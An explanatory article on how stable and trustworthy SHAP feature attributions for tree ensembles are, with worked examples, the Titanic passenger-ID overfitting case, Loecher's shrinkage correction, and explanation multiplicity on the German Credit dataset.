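# How reliable SHAP explanations of tree models are for single predictions and for whole datasets

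## How SHAP divides a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining the output of a machine-learning model. It starts with the difference between a single prediction, such as a patient's estimated risk of death, and an average prediction. It then divides that difference among the model's inputs, called features, such as age, blood pressure and sex. Each feature's share is its SHAP value, or attribution. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington introduced the method in 2017. They took the rule for dividing the difference from Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 had worked out how to share the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players.

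For most kinds of model, exact SHAP values take too long to compute, so software estimates them by sampling. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP computes them exactly and quickly. These models are common in lending and medicine, where people act on explanations. Lenders in the United States must tell refused applicants the main factors behind the refusal, and *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues, 2023) points to feature attributions as a way of finding those factors. But exact SHAP values do not guarantee that an applicant would get the same factors if the lender retrained its model or compared her with a different set of customers.

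### Trees and sums of trees

A decision tree sends each case through a series of tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold (for example, is age above 60?). The case ends at a leaf, and the number at that leaf is the prediction. During training, the algorithm tries many features and thresholds at each step and keeps the split that best separates the training cases.

A single tree is usually a crude predictor, so practitioners combine many into a tree ensemble. A random forest trains each tree independently on a random resample of the training rows, usually considering only a random subset of features at each split, and averages the trees' outputs. Gradient boosting trains its trees in sequence, fitting each new tree to the residuals, which are the errors left by all the earlier trees combined, and sums the trees' outputs. XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost are popular implementations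 of gradient boosting. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) traces in detail how this sequential dependence affects explanations.

Nobody can understand an ensemble of this kind by following the tests in its trees. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a boosted mortality model with 6,765 trees, each up to four levels deep, so one person's risk score is a sum of 6,765 leaf values.

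### The Shapley formula

Shapley's rule treats the features as players who join a game one at a time. Before any feature is known, the output is the average prediction. As each feature's value is revealed, the rule credits that feature with the resulting change in the expected output. Once every feature is known, the output equals the actual prediction. A feature's credit depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so the rule averages it over all possible orders.

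With M features, and with v(S) for the expected output when only the features in a set S are known, the SHAP value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes feature i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second bracket is the change from adding i to S.

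Everything in the formula is fixed arithmetic except the value function, v. A tree model needs a value for every feature it tests, so someone has to decide what the output is when a feature is "unknown". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of attribution methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this as often the most consequential modelling choice in the procedure.

The interventional method fills in values from other cases, using a set of rows called the background data that the analyst supplies. To find v(S), the software keeps the explained case's values for the features in S, takes the rest from a background row, and runs the model. It does this for every background row and averages the results.

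A tree small enough to do by hand shows the whole calculation. It has two yes-or-no features, A and B, and gives these outputs:

- f(0,0) = 0.1
- f(1,0) = 0.3
- f(0,1) = 0.2
- f(1,1) = 0.8

The first number in each bracket is A and the second is B. The background data contain the four combinations equally often. The case to explain is (1,1), for which the prediction is 0.8.

| Known features | Outputs to average | Value function |
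|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.35 |
| A = 1 | 0.3, 0.8 | 0.55 |
| B = 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.50 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

The baseline is 0.35 and the prediction is 0.80, so SHAP divides 0.45 between A and B. Adding A first raises the output to 0.55, and adding B then raises it to 0.80, so A contributes 0.20 and B contributes 0.25. Adding B first raises the output to 0.50, and adding A then raises it to 0.80, so B contributes 0.15 and A contributes 0.30. Averaging the two orders gives A a SHAP value of 0.25 and B a SHAP value of 0.20.

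Feature A alone raises the output by 0.20 and feature B alone raises it by 0.15, but together they raise it by 0.45. The extra 0.10 comes from the combination, and the Shapley rule gives each feature half of it.

### Following the tree's own counts

TreeSHAP can also run without background data. A trained tree usually stores how many training rows went down each branch, and the path-dependent version of the algorithm uses those counts. It starts at the top of the tree and follows the case's own branch whenever a test uses a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights them by their training counts.

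When all four leaves of the small tree hold the same number of training rows, the answer is the same as before, 0.25 and 0.20. The two methods give different answers when the features are correlated. Suppose that among 100 training rows, 40 have neither A nor B, 40 have both, and 10 have each feature alone. The average prediction is now 0.41, which leaves 0.39 to divide between A and B for the case (1,1).

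| Rule for unknown features | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional, with the 100 rows as background | 0.220 | 0.170 |
| Path-dependent, in a tree that tests A first | 0.295 | 0.095 |
| Path-dependent, in a tree that tests B first | 0.130 | 0.260 |
| Conditional: average only over rows that match the known values | 0.205 | 0.185 |

The values in each of the four rows come from the Shapley formula and add up to 0.39. The middle two rows describe trees with identical outputs for every possible input, but the feature with more credit differs between them. When A is at the top, knowing that A = 1 leads to a branch where 40 of the 50 training rows also have B = 1, so A gets extra credit because B is usually 1 there too. When only B = 1 is known, B gets no such credit, because the calculation has already split evenly between A's two branches before it reaches the test on B. If the order of the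 tests is swapped, B gets the extra credit instead.

Filom and colleagues built a more pointed example of the same kind. Their two trees compute the same function and score almost equally on the criteria that training algorithms use to choose splits, so training could plausibly produce either. Yet the top feature under path-dependent TreeSHAP differs between the trees for at least 27% of the data. More data would not fix this, because path-dependent values do not in general converge to the interventional or the conditional ones. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (2024) proves the same point with another pair of trees. Interventional values depend only on the model's inputs and outputs, which is a strong reason to prefer them when the goal is to explain the model itself.

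Analysts can easily choose a value function by accident. In the 2019 paper by Lundberg and colleagues, the software's default was the path-dependent method, which uses the tree's counts. When Filom and colleagues wrote, the default was the interventional method. According to the current SHAP documentation, the software has, since version 0.47, used the interventional method if the analyst supplies background data and the path-dependent method otherwise. Leaving out that optional argument therefore changes the value function without producing an error message.

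### What TreeSHAP computes, and the case for it

Computing the formula directly means evaluating every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) describes a faster algorithm for trees. It passes down the tree once, tracking the proportion of all subsets, grouped by size, that would reach each leaf. For M features and T trees with at most L leaves and depth D, the running time falls from the order of TL2ᴹ to the order of TLD². A model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain. The SHAP values of a sum of trees are the sums of the trees' SHAP values, so the algorithm can process each tree in an ensemble separately. The running time of the interventional version grows in proportion to the number of background rows.

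"Exact" here means that the result equals the Shapley formula's value for a given model, case and value function, with no sampling of subsets. Attributions are in the units of the model's output, which are log-odds by default for a two-class XGBoost model and probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests, so an attribution of 0.25 means different things in the two.

*From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, makes the fullest case for individual explanations of this kind. It begins with local accuracy, which means that the baseline and the SHAP values add up to the prediction. The next property, consistency, means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, that feature's attribution must not fall. Only the Shapley formula satisfies both properties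 and a minor third condition, that a feature with no effect on the value function gets an attribution of zero.

Older methods lack consistency, so they can give a feature less credit in a model where it matters more. The 2018 paper illustrates this with a model of disease risk that outputs 80 when a patient has both fever and cough and roughly 0 otherwise. A second model adds 10 points whenever the patient has a cough. The Saabas method, an earlier heuristic, follows the patient's path through the tree and credits each feature with the change in expected output at its own split. For a patient with both symptoms, it gives cough 40 points in the first model but only 25 in the second, because the second tree tests cough first. The SHAP value of cough rises from 30 to 35. Lundberg and colleagues also showed the first model to 34 people and asked them to divide the 60 points above the average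 risk between the two symptoms. The most common response was an even split, which matches the SHAP values.

These properties guarantee less than they may seem to. The uniqueness proof assumes that a value function has already been chosen, and all four divisions of 0.39 above add up correctly. Consistency also doesn't guarantee that a feature will receive similar credit in two models trained on the same data. It applies when one model is known to depend on the feature more than the other does, and retraining a model doesn't establish that.

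Explanations of single predictions can also be combined to study a whole dataset. TreeSHAP is fast enough for an analyst to explain every row and look at the results together. Lundberg and colleagues did this for hospital records, using SHAP to divide the model's error, rather than its prediction, among the features. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The fault was not visible in the model's overall error, but it was clear in the plot for one of the rooms.

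### Global importance

The usual summary of many explanations is global importance, the average absolute SHAP value of a feature over a dataset, or mean |SHAP|. For the small tree with the four cases equally common, the calculation looks like this:

| Case (A, B) | Prediction | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| (1,0) | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.20 |
| (0,1) | 0.2 | −0.25 | 0.10 |
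| (0,0) | 0.1 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Average absolute value | | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Absolute values are necessary because the signed values in each column average to zero. A is the more important feature globally, but for the case (1,0), B has the larger attribution, and it lowers the prediction. Lundberg and colleagues saw the same pattern in their mortality data, which covered 14,407 people and 79 features. Some medical measurements with low global importance made a very large difference to the predictions for a few individuals. A global ranking is therefore a poor guide to any one person's explanation.

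### How an exact number can be noisy

SHAP values of tree models are calculated exactly, but they are still noisy because what goes into the calculation could have been different. Similarly, a pollster can average 1,000 survey answers without arithmetical error, but a second survey will give a different average.

The background data are one such ingredient. Lundberg and colleagues claim "no estimation variability" for their method, except for noise from the choice of background. They used 200 background rows, and the SHAP documentation suggests 100 to 1,000. Filom and colleagues show that if the rows are drawn at random from the training data, the variance of the error is inversely proportional to the number of rows. However, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) stress in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that a different background distribution changes the quantity being estimated, so two explanations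 can differ even when neither contains an error.

Training also involves random choices, such as which rows each tree in a forest receives, and a number called the seed fixes them. A different seed, or a different training sample from the same population, gives a different model, often with nearly the same accuracy. Lundberg and colleagues left retraining out of their benchmark of explanation methods because retrained models "can swap dependence among correlated input features".

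Hwang and colleagues tried to separate these sources. They retrained models under five seeds with the explainer's settings fixed, then held each model fixed while drawing five sets of 100 background rows. Retraining generally caused more disagreement than the explainer on two small datasets, with 392 and 988 cases, but the explainer caused more on two datasets of about 45,000 cases. They used a general-purpose explainer that approximates SHAP values by sampling, so their figures do not apply directly to TreeSHAP. But on three of the four datasets, the explainer was allowed enough evaluations to cover every subset of features, so much of the variation there presumably came from the background rows. An exact algorithm using 100 random rows would have that variation too.

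An attribution or ranking is stable if it changes little when something that should not matter changes. What should not matter depends on what the reader wants to know. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) distinguish between explaining the model and explaining the data, two purposes that are easy to confuse.

One purpose of explaining a prediction is to find out what a particular model did. A person who was refused a loan, for example, wants an explanation of the model that the bank used. Chen and colleagues trained a model of loan default, then changed hypothetical applicants' features to the average value one at a time, in the order that the SHAP values suggested. The predicted risk fell much faster when they used interventional SHAP values than when they used conditional ones, which can give credit to features that the model does not use. In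 their model of five-year mortality, conditional SHAP values gave credit to body mass index although it was not an input.

The other purpose is to learn about the world rather than about one particular model, as when a biologist looks for genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 than interventional values did, because they spread credit across correlated genes that a sparse model had dropped. Interventional values also did better when the researchers switched to a type of regression that keeps correlated features together. All of these models were linear, but the distinction also applies to trees. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* (2026), a study of models that predict students' answers, applies it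 to TreeSHAP and concludes that no single treatment of omitted features is correct.

A retrained model is irrelevant to the refused applicant because it did not make the decision, but the background data still matter because they determine whom she is compared with. Retraining matters a great deal to the biologist. If a gene's credit vanishes when the model is retrained with a new seed, while accuracy stays the same, the original attribution was weak evidence about biology. Even an attribution that is stable across seeds would not establish a cause. Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions are causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Researchers rarely state these assumptions, and they hold even less often than they are stated.

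Studies that compare feature rankings often use Spearman correlation and Jaccard overlap. Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree over their whole length, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Jaccard overlap compares two top-k sets (the k features with the largest absolute attributions). It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one, so two top-three lists that share two features score 2/4, or 0.5. The two measures can identify different models as the steadiest. When *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compared retrained models, a linear model had the steadiest ranking by Spearman correlation, but tree ensembles had the steadiest top five by Jaccard overlap. The ensembles had many features with near-zero attributions, which kept changing places at the bottom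 of the list and lowered the Spearman correlation.

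## The Titanic passenger whose ID number seemed to matter

The passenger list of the Titanic is a common practice dataset in statistics. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, used it to train a random forest that predicts survival from four features: age, sex, ticket class and passenger ID, an arbitrary number that identifies each passenger's record. In the prediction for passenger 42, the ID had the second-largest SHAP value, and ticket class had by far the smallest.

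The ID might have been informative, for example if the passenger list had been sorted in a meaningful way. To check, Loecher shuffled the IDs at random. The spread of their SHAP values barely changed, so those values did not come from a real pattern in the numbering. They were also calculated correctly, and reflected the forest's learned use of the ID.

### Why trees split on an ID number

Training keeps the best split at each step, so a feature that allows more splits has more chances to be chosen. Sex has two values here, so it allows one split. Class, treated as a number from 1 to 3, allows two. Everyone has a different ID, so a group of 700 passengers can be split on ID in 699 places. Most of these splits are useless, but the best of 699 chance results usually beats the best of one or two.

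Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, compare this to multiple testing, where a researcher who runs enough tests will find something by chance. Features with unordered categories can have the same advantage. Two categories allow one split, four allow seven, and each further category roughly doubles the number of possible splits.

Near the top, a tree usually splits on a strong feature such as sex rather than on the ID. Further down, a group might contain eight third-class men, one of whom survived. Sex and class cannot separate him from the others because all eight have the same values. The ID can always isolate him in at most two splits. If the settings allow a leaf to hold a single passenger, the tree can keep splitting until the survivor has his own leaf, with a predicted survival probability of 1. Age can isolate passengers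 in much the same way, since it also has many distinct values.

Resampling makes the problem worse. A forest usually draws each tree's rows with replacement, so some passengers appear two or three times and others not at all, which exaggerates chance patterns. Strobl and colleagues showed this by running a standard test of association on unrelated variables. After resampling, the test indicated associations too often, especially for variables with more categories.

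Leaf size matters too. In *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2019) studied impurity importance, an older score that adds up the improvement from all of a feature's splits. For n rows, p features, a maximum depth of d and at least m rows in each leaf, they proved that the expected total importance of the noise features is at most a constant times d log(np)/m, so the bound is higher when leaves are smaller. In their simulation with 200 rows, the noise features' importance fell sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50.

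Collecting more data does not remove trees' bias toward features with many values. Li and Melikechi (*Just add noise*, 2026) proved that if no feature predicts the outcome, the probability that a tree's first split uses a continuous feature instead of a categorical one approaches 1 as the number of rows grows.

Li and Melikechi also simulated an outcome that was the sum of a continuous feature, a two-valued feature and random noise, all with the same variance. The two features contributed equally, but the continuous one received two-thirds of the impurity importance. Once a tree has split on a two-valued feature, it cannot use that feature again later in the same branch, so the continuous feature gets the credit for every later split that fits noise. When they added a tiny random number to each value of the two-valued feature, that feature allowed as many splits as the continuous one, and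 each received half the importance. This is good evidence that the number of possible splits causes the imbalance. Adding random numbers does not solve the Titanic problem, though, because the trees still fit the noise and only spread the credit for it more evenly.

### How the overfitting enters SHAP values

These proofs concern impurity importance, but SHAP values depend on the same splits. For the survivor in the group of eight, the expected output is low when his ID is unknown, because the calculation averages over other possible IDs and most of them lead to leaves for men who died. When his ID is known, he reaches his own leaf and the output rises to 1. The Shapley formula gives the ID a share of that rise. The resulting SHAP value describes the tree correctly, but the leaf exists only because the training data included this survivor.

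Suppose another third-class man, who was not in the training data, has a neighbouring ID and lands in the same leaf. His ID also gets a large positive SHAP value, although it has no bearing on his chances of survival. So the ID can have large SHAP values for both training and new passengers, but the values tend to match who survived only among the training passengers.

A forest trains each tree on a resample that contains, on average, about 63% of the training rows. Those rows are in-bag for that tree, and the rest are out-of-bag. A training passenger's SHAP value therefore averages over many trees that were trained on his outcome and some that were not. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, blamed this mixture for the importance of the passenger ID. However, he found that using only out-of-bag values was not enough to remove that importance,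 because taking absolute values prevents random positive and negative credits from cancelling out.

He multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's outcome (1 for survival, 0 for death) and then averaged the results without taking absolute values. The ID's values then cancelled out, which eliminated its spurious importance. But this method works only as a summary of many passengers, so it cannot correct the explanation for passenger 42.

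### A simulation with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct attributions for the Titanic data, so Loecher also used simulated data, following a design by Strobl and colleagues. Each dataset had 120 rows, a yes-or-no outcome and five features. The first feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. In one version, no feature was informative. In the other, only the two-category feature was informative, and the chance of a "yes" was 35% in one category and 65% in the other. For each version, he trained a 400-tree forest 100 times.

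Mean |SHAP| was higher for the features with many values, even though none of the five features was informative and a fair score would not have favoured any of them. In the second version, the uninformative features still received inflated scores, which distorted the ranking. Impurity importance had the same bias, but it was more severe.

The bias can inflate the importance of noise features without ranking them above a real one. Whether the ranking changes depends partly on how strong the real signal is. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) describes a similar simulation in which only the feature with the least varied values was informative, and impurity importance was the only score compared there that failed to identify it.

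Loecher next looked for a way to tell the two kinds of credit apart. He split the data into two parts, trained a separate forest on each, and used both forests to explain the same rows. The SHAP values were in-sample for the forest trained on those rows and out-of-sample for the other. For each feature, he measured how well the in-sample values predicted the out-of-sample ones, using R², the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for. This test used 240 rows and a stronger signal, with a 25% chance of a "yes" in one category and 75% in the other.

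| Feature | Possible values | R² between in-sample and out-of-sample SHAP values |
|---|---|---|
| X1 (noise) | Continuous | 0.038 |
| X2 (informative) | 2 | 0.91 |
| X3 (noise) | 4 | 0.004 |
| X4 (noise) | 10 | 0.05 |
| X5 (noise) | 20 | 0.044 |

Both forests had learned the same relationship for X2, so they gave each row nearly the same SHAP value for it. Their splits on the other features reflected chance patterns in the rows each had trained on, so a row's SHAP values for those features in one forest did not match those in the other. Loecher suggests using these correlations to detect overfitting in individual features. A model's overall accuracy is less useful for this, because a noise feature may badly distort the explanations while hardly reducing accuracy.

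The gap is this clear partly because the set-up had one strong feature and four that were pure noise. A feature with a weak but real effect would presumably fall somewhere in between, and the test has no natural cut-off for deciding whether to group it with the strong feature or with the noise.

### Shrinking the SHAP values

Loecher's correction uses the same comparison and has three steps:

1. For each feature j, fit a straight line that predicts the out-of-sample SHAP values from the in-sample ones, and call its slope βⱼ.
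2. Multiply every in-sample SHAP value of that feature by βⱼ.
3. For each case, multiply all the shrunk values by a common factor, so that they again add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction.

If φⱼ(x) is the original SHAP value of feature j for case x, the corrected value is

γ(x) βⱼ φⱼ(x), where γ(x) = Σ φₖ(x) / Σ βₖ φₖ(x)

and both sums run over all the features. A slope near 1 leaves a feature's values almost unchanged before the third step, and a slope near 0 removes them. A random forest does not need a second model for this, because its in-bag and out-of-bag values can play the two roles. In the simulations, this cheaper version worked about as well as training two forests. Both versions shrank the noise features towards zero and hardly altered X2.

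On the Titanic data, the correction shrank the SHAP values of the ID and age. In the corrected explanation for passenger 42, the ID contributes very little, and the values still add up to the same prediction.

### Can one slope repair one explanation?

Loecher writes that his main aim was to correct global scores. There is good reason not to rely on the method for a single passenger, because it gives every passenger the same slope for a given feature. Suppose being very young really did improve a child's chances of survival, while the forest's splits on age among adults were mostly noise. The slope for age would be a compromise between the two, so the correction would shrink the SHAP values for age too much for children and too little for adults.

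The third step can cause a stranger problem. Take two imaginary passengers and a model with only two features, sex with a slope of 1 and ID with a slope of 0.1.

| | Sex | ID | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger A, original | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.35 |
| Passenger A, shrunk | +0.20 | +0.015 | +0.215 |
| Passenger A, rescaled | +0.326 | +0.024 | +0.35 |
| Passenger B, original | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
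| Passenger B, shrunk | +0.10 | −0.015 | +0.085 |
| Passenger B, rescaled | −0.059 | +0.009 | −0.05 |

Passenger A's corrected explanation looks sensible, but passenger B's has the wrong signs. Sex raised B's predicted chance of survival, yet the corrected explanation shows it lowering that chance. This happens whenever shrinking changes the sign of the total, because the common factor is then negative. If the shrunk total is close to zero, the factor becomes very large and inflates all the values.

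The ID lowered the forest's prediction for B. If the explanation must still add up to that prediction, the decrease has to be attributed to some other feature instead. Leaving out the third step avoids this, but the values then no longer account for the whole prediction.

Loecher states that rescaling restores local accuracy and that the method preserves consistency. The consistency claim is hard to reconcile with the uniqueness result for SHAP values, which implies that any values that differ from the Shapley formula's lack at least one of the required properties.

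A finer correction would give different parts of a tree different slopes. *Local MDI+* (Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues, 2025) does something close to this. It turns every split in a tree into a regression variable, adds the original features, and fits the regression to both in-bag and out-of-bag rows with a penalty on large coefficients. Each split has its own coefficient, so a feature can lose credit in one part of the tree and keep it in another.

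On twelve real datasets, the features this method selected for each case gave predictions about 10% better on average than those selected by other methods, including TreeSHAP. Its rankings also changed less when the researchers retrained the forest with a different seed. But the attributions come from the new regression and add up to its output, which can differ from the forest's. They may describe the data better, but they do not explain the forest's prediction for passenger 42.

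### Two tests with different results

To test his correction as a global method, Loecher used a harder simulation from Li and colleagues. It has 50 independent features, the first with two possible values, the second with three, and so on up to 51. Only five features, all among the first ten, affect the outcome. This is difficult for tree-based scores because those five features have few values and most of the noise features have many. The signal is also weak, since the chance of a positive outcome ranges only from about 27% to 73%.

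The test uses AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well an importance score separates real features from noise. Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen real feature has a higher score than a randomly chosen noise feature. Perfect separation gives 1 and random guessing gives 0.5. Ordinary SHAP values reached 0.66, out-of-bag values 0.73 and shrunk values 0.89. Impurity importance reached 0.10, so it usually ranked noise above the real features.

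Three years later, *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test while evaluating its own method, which replaces each SHAP value with a range. This time, the shrunk values did worst of the three.

| | Loecher's test (2023) | Rerun (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Trees | 100 | 100 |
| Minimum leaf size | 1 | Tuned: 5, 10 or 20 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 5 |
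| AUC, ordinary SHAP | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| AUC, out-of-bag SHAP | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| AUC, shrunk SHAP | 0.89 | 0.79 |

Zhu and colleagues do not restate the number of trees or the leaf sizes for this rerun, so those settings are taken from their general protocol. In a 2020 paper, Loecher reports the same figures for ordinary and out-of-bag SHAP values but gives the number of rows in the data as 1,000, so one of the two row counts is probably a mistake.

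Larger leaves probably explain only part of the improvement in ordinary SHAP values. When Li and colleagues ran the test with 1,000 rows, the AUC of SHAP rose by 0.13, from 0.55 with a minimum leaf size of 1 to 0.68 with a minimum of 100. Between Loecher's test and the rerun, the AUC rose by 0.16 with a much smaller change in leaf size.

The choice of rows to explain may account for much of the rest. Zhu and colleagues average their scores over held-out test rows, while Loecher's ordinary SHAP values mix in-bag and out-of-bag credit. In his 2020 results, in-bag values alone had an AUC of 0.56, the mixture 0.66 and out-of-bag values 0.73. If the "ordinary" values in the rerun were already out-of-sample, that would help explain why they scored almost as well as the out-of-bag ones.

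Neither difference directly explains why shrinking helped in one test and hurt in the other, but chance might. Each repetition compares only five real features with 45 noise features. By a standard approximation, a single AUC has a standard deviation of about 0.12, so an average of five repetitions would have a standard error of about 0.05. The order of the three results in the rerun could easily be due to chance, although all three methods were presumably tested on the same datasets, which makes the differences between them somewhat more reliable than that standard error suggests. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the fall from 0.89 to 0.79.

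Errors in the slopes may also be part of the cause. Before rescaling, a feature's corrected global importance is its original importance multiplied by the size of its slope, so any error in the slope directly affects the ranking. In a forest with tiny leaves, the correction removes so much noise that this hardly matters. With larger leaves there is less noise to remove, and slope errors could outweigh the benefit of the correction. This is a guess, because neither paper varies the leaf size while testing the correction. Running 100 repetitions at several leaf sizes would be a simple test.

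Out-of-bag SHAP values did better than ordinary ones in both tests, though only by 0.03 in the rerun. The much larger advantage of shrunk values has appeared only in Loecher's own test, which used fully grown trees. Someone who wants to rank real influences across a whole dataset therefore has better reason to use larger leaves and out-of-sample rows than to rely on the slopes.

### When the ID deserves its credit

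Loecher cautions that the inflated credit is a bias only for someone using the explanations to learn about the world rather than the model. In the model, he writes, it "actually represents a true effect", because the trees use features with many categories more often and place them nearer the top.

Passenger 42's original explanation was therefore a fair account of what this forest did. The ID affected the prediction, and a different ID could have given the same person a different predicted chance of survival. The corrected explanation is closer to what a historian would want to know, but it hides a defect in the model. If a bank's model used loan application numbers in the same way, the uncorrected SHAP values would reveal it. The bank could then use the slopes to find which other features the model had overfitted, and retrain it without them.

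## One credit model, two explanations of the same refusal

German Credit is a public dataset of loan applicants, each labelled a good or bad credit risk. Hwang and colleagues trained a neural network on it and used SHAP to explain the prediction for applicant 187, whom the network rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. The three features with the largest attributions were credit amount, existing credits and loan length. When the researchers ran SHAP again on the same network and applicant, the top three were savings, checking account status and credit history.

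A lender that has to give the main reasons for a refusal could have sent either list. The first suggests asking for a smaller loan, and the second suggests building up savings. Over five runs, the attributions varied as follows:

| Feature | Median SHAP value | Lowest and highest | Best and worst rank | Runs in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
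| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

No two of the five runs had the same top three features. The medians of the first four features lie within 0.017 of each other, while each feature's value varied by at least 0.037 between runs, so the order was largely due to chance.

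Applicant 187 is an extreme case. No feature ranked in this applicant's top three in at least four of the five runs, while three features did for the median applicant in the test data. Hwang and colleagues call this kind of disagreement "explanation multiplicity", meaning that one method gives substantially different explanations when applied repeatedly to the same case.

### Two sources of randomness

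The explanations came from Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values for any kind of model by fitting a regression. It looks for one number per feature such that, for each set S of known features, the baseline plus the numbers for the features in S comes close to v(S). With M features, the regression gives the set S a weight of

(M − 1) / [ C × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C is the number of sets of the same size as S. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the regression returns the exact SHAP values if it includes every set.

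Applicant 187 has 16 features, which can form 65,536 sets, and Kernel SHAP evaluated at most 1,024 of them. A set of one feature has 3,432 times the weight of a set of eight, but the 12,870 sets of eight together have almost a quarter as much weight as all the one-feature sets combined. The estimate therefore depends on which of the larger sets were sampled.

The other source of randomness is the background data. Each run drew 100 random rows from the training data to fill in the unknown features. The two-feature tree from the first section shows how much these rows can matter. Its outputs are 0.1 for (0,0), 0.3 for (1,0), 0.2 for (0,1) and 0.8 for (1,1), and the case to explain is again (1,1).

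If the background is the single row (1,0), the baseline is 0.3. Revealing that A = 1 changes nothing, because the background row already has A = 1. Revealing that B = 1 raises the output from 0.3 to 0.8, whether or not A is known. A therefore gets 0 and B gets 0.50. With all four rows as background, A had the larger share, 0.25 compared with 0.20 for B.

| Background row (A, B) | Baseline | SHAP value of A | SHAP value of B |
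|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| (1,0) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (0,1) | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 |
| (1,1) | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The last row matches the earlier calculation because interventional SHAP values are always averages of the values computed against each background row separately. Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show this in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) uses this result to compute SHAP values for trees.

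This lets us calculate how often a random background would reverse the order of A and B. Suppose an analyst draws 100 rows from a population in which the four combinations are equally common. On average A leads B by 0.05, but the lead varies between rows with a standard deviation of 0.39. Averaging over 100 rows reduces the standard deviation to 0.039, so B comes out ahead in about one draw in ten. With 1,000 rows, it almost never does. The calculation doesn't involve sampling feature subsets, so exact TreeSHAP would behave the same way.

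Both sources seem to have contributed to the disagreement on German Credit. When Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training rows as the background, so none were drawn at random, the top three features still changed in about 9–13% of comparisons for the neural networks. Subset sampling probably caused these changes. On a diabetes dataset with eight features, Kernel SHAP could evaluate all 256 subsets, and using the full training data reduced the disagreement to roughly zero.

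### Varying one seed at a time

Applicant 187's explanations changed although the model stayed the same, but retraining can change explanations too. Hwang and colleagues compared the two effects with the experiment described in the first section, which they call a dual-seed protocol. A model seed controls training, and an explainer seed controls which background rows are drawn. Five runs make ten pairs, so each case has ten comparisons for each kind of seed.

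They applied this protocol to four datasets:

- Diabetes, with 392 cases and 8 features
- German Credit, with 988 cases and 16 features
- Give Me Some Credit, with 45,000 borrowers and 10 features, where the task is to predict serious payment problems
- ACS Income, with 45,960 people and 8 features, where the task is to predict whether income is above $50,000

On each dataset they trained a single decision tree, a random forest, an XGBoost model and two neural networks. One of the networks was an FT-Transformer, the type that refused applicant 187.

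Retraining mattered more on the two small datasets, and the background draw mattered more on the two large ones. Dataset size is a plausible reason. With a few hundred training rows, a new seed can easily produce a different model. With about 36,000, retrained models should be more alike, but a draw of 100 background rows is about as noisy as on the small datasets. Four datasets cannot establish that size is the cause, since they differ in many other ways, and some models were exceptions to the pattern.

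When Kernel SHAP evaluates only some of the subsets, its seed setting does not control which ones it picks. Varying the protocol's "explainer seed" on German Credit therefore mixes the effects of new background rows and new subsets.

### Small distances, different reasons

Whether two explanations count as different depends on how the researcher measures the difference. Suppose four features have SHAP values of 0.050, 0.045, 0.040 and 0.038 in one run, and the last two swap values in the next. The Euclidean distance between the two lists (the square root of the sum of squared differences) is only about 0.003. But the top three now includes a different feature, so someone who sees only those three gets a different reason.

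Hwang and colleagues used both kinds of measure. They compared top-three sets by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the Jaccard overlap. It is 0 if the sets are identical, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do.

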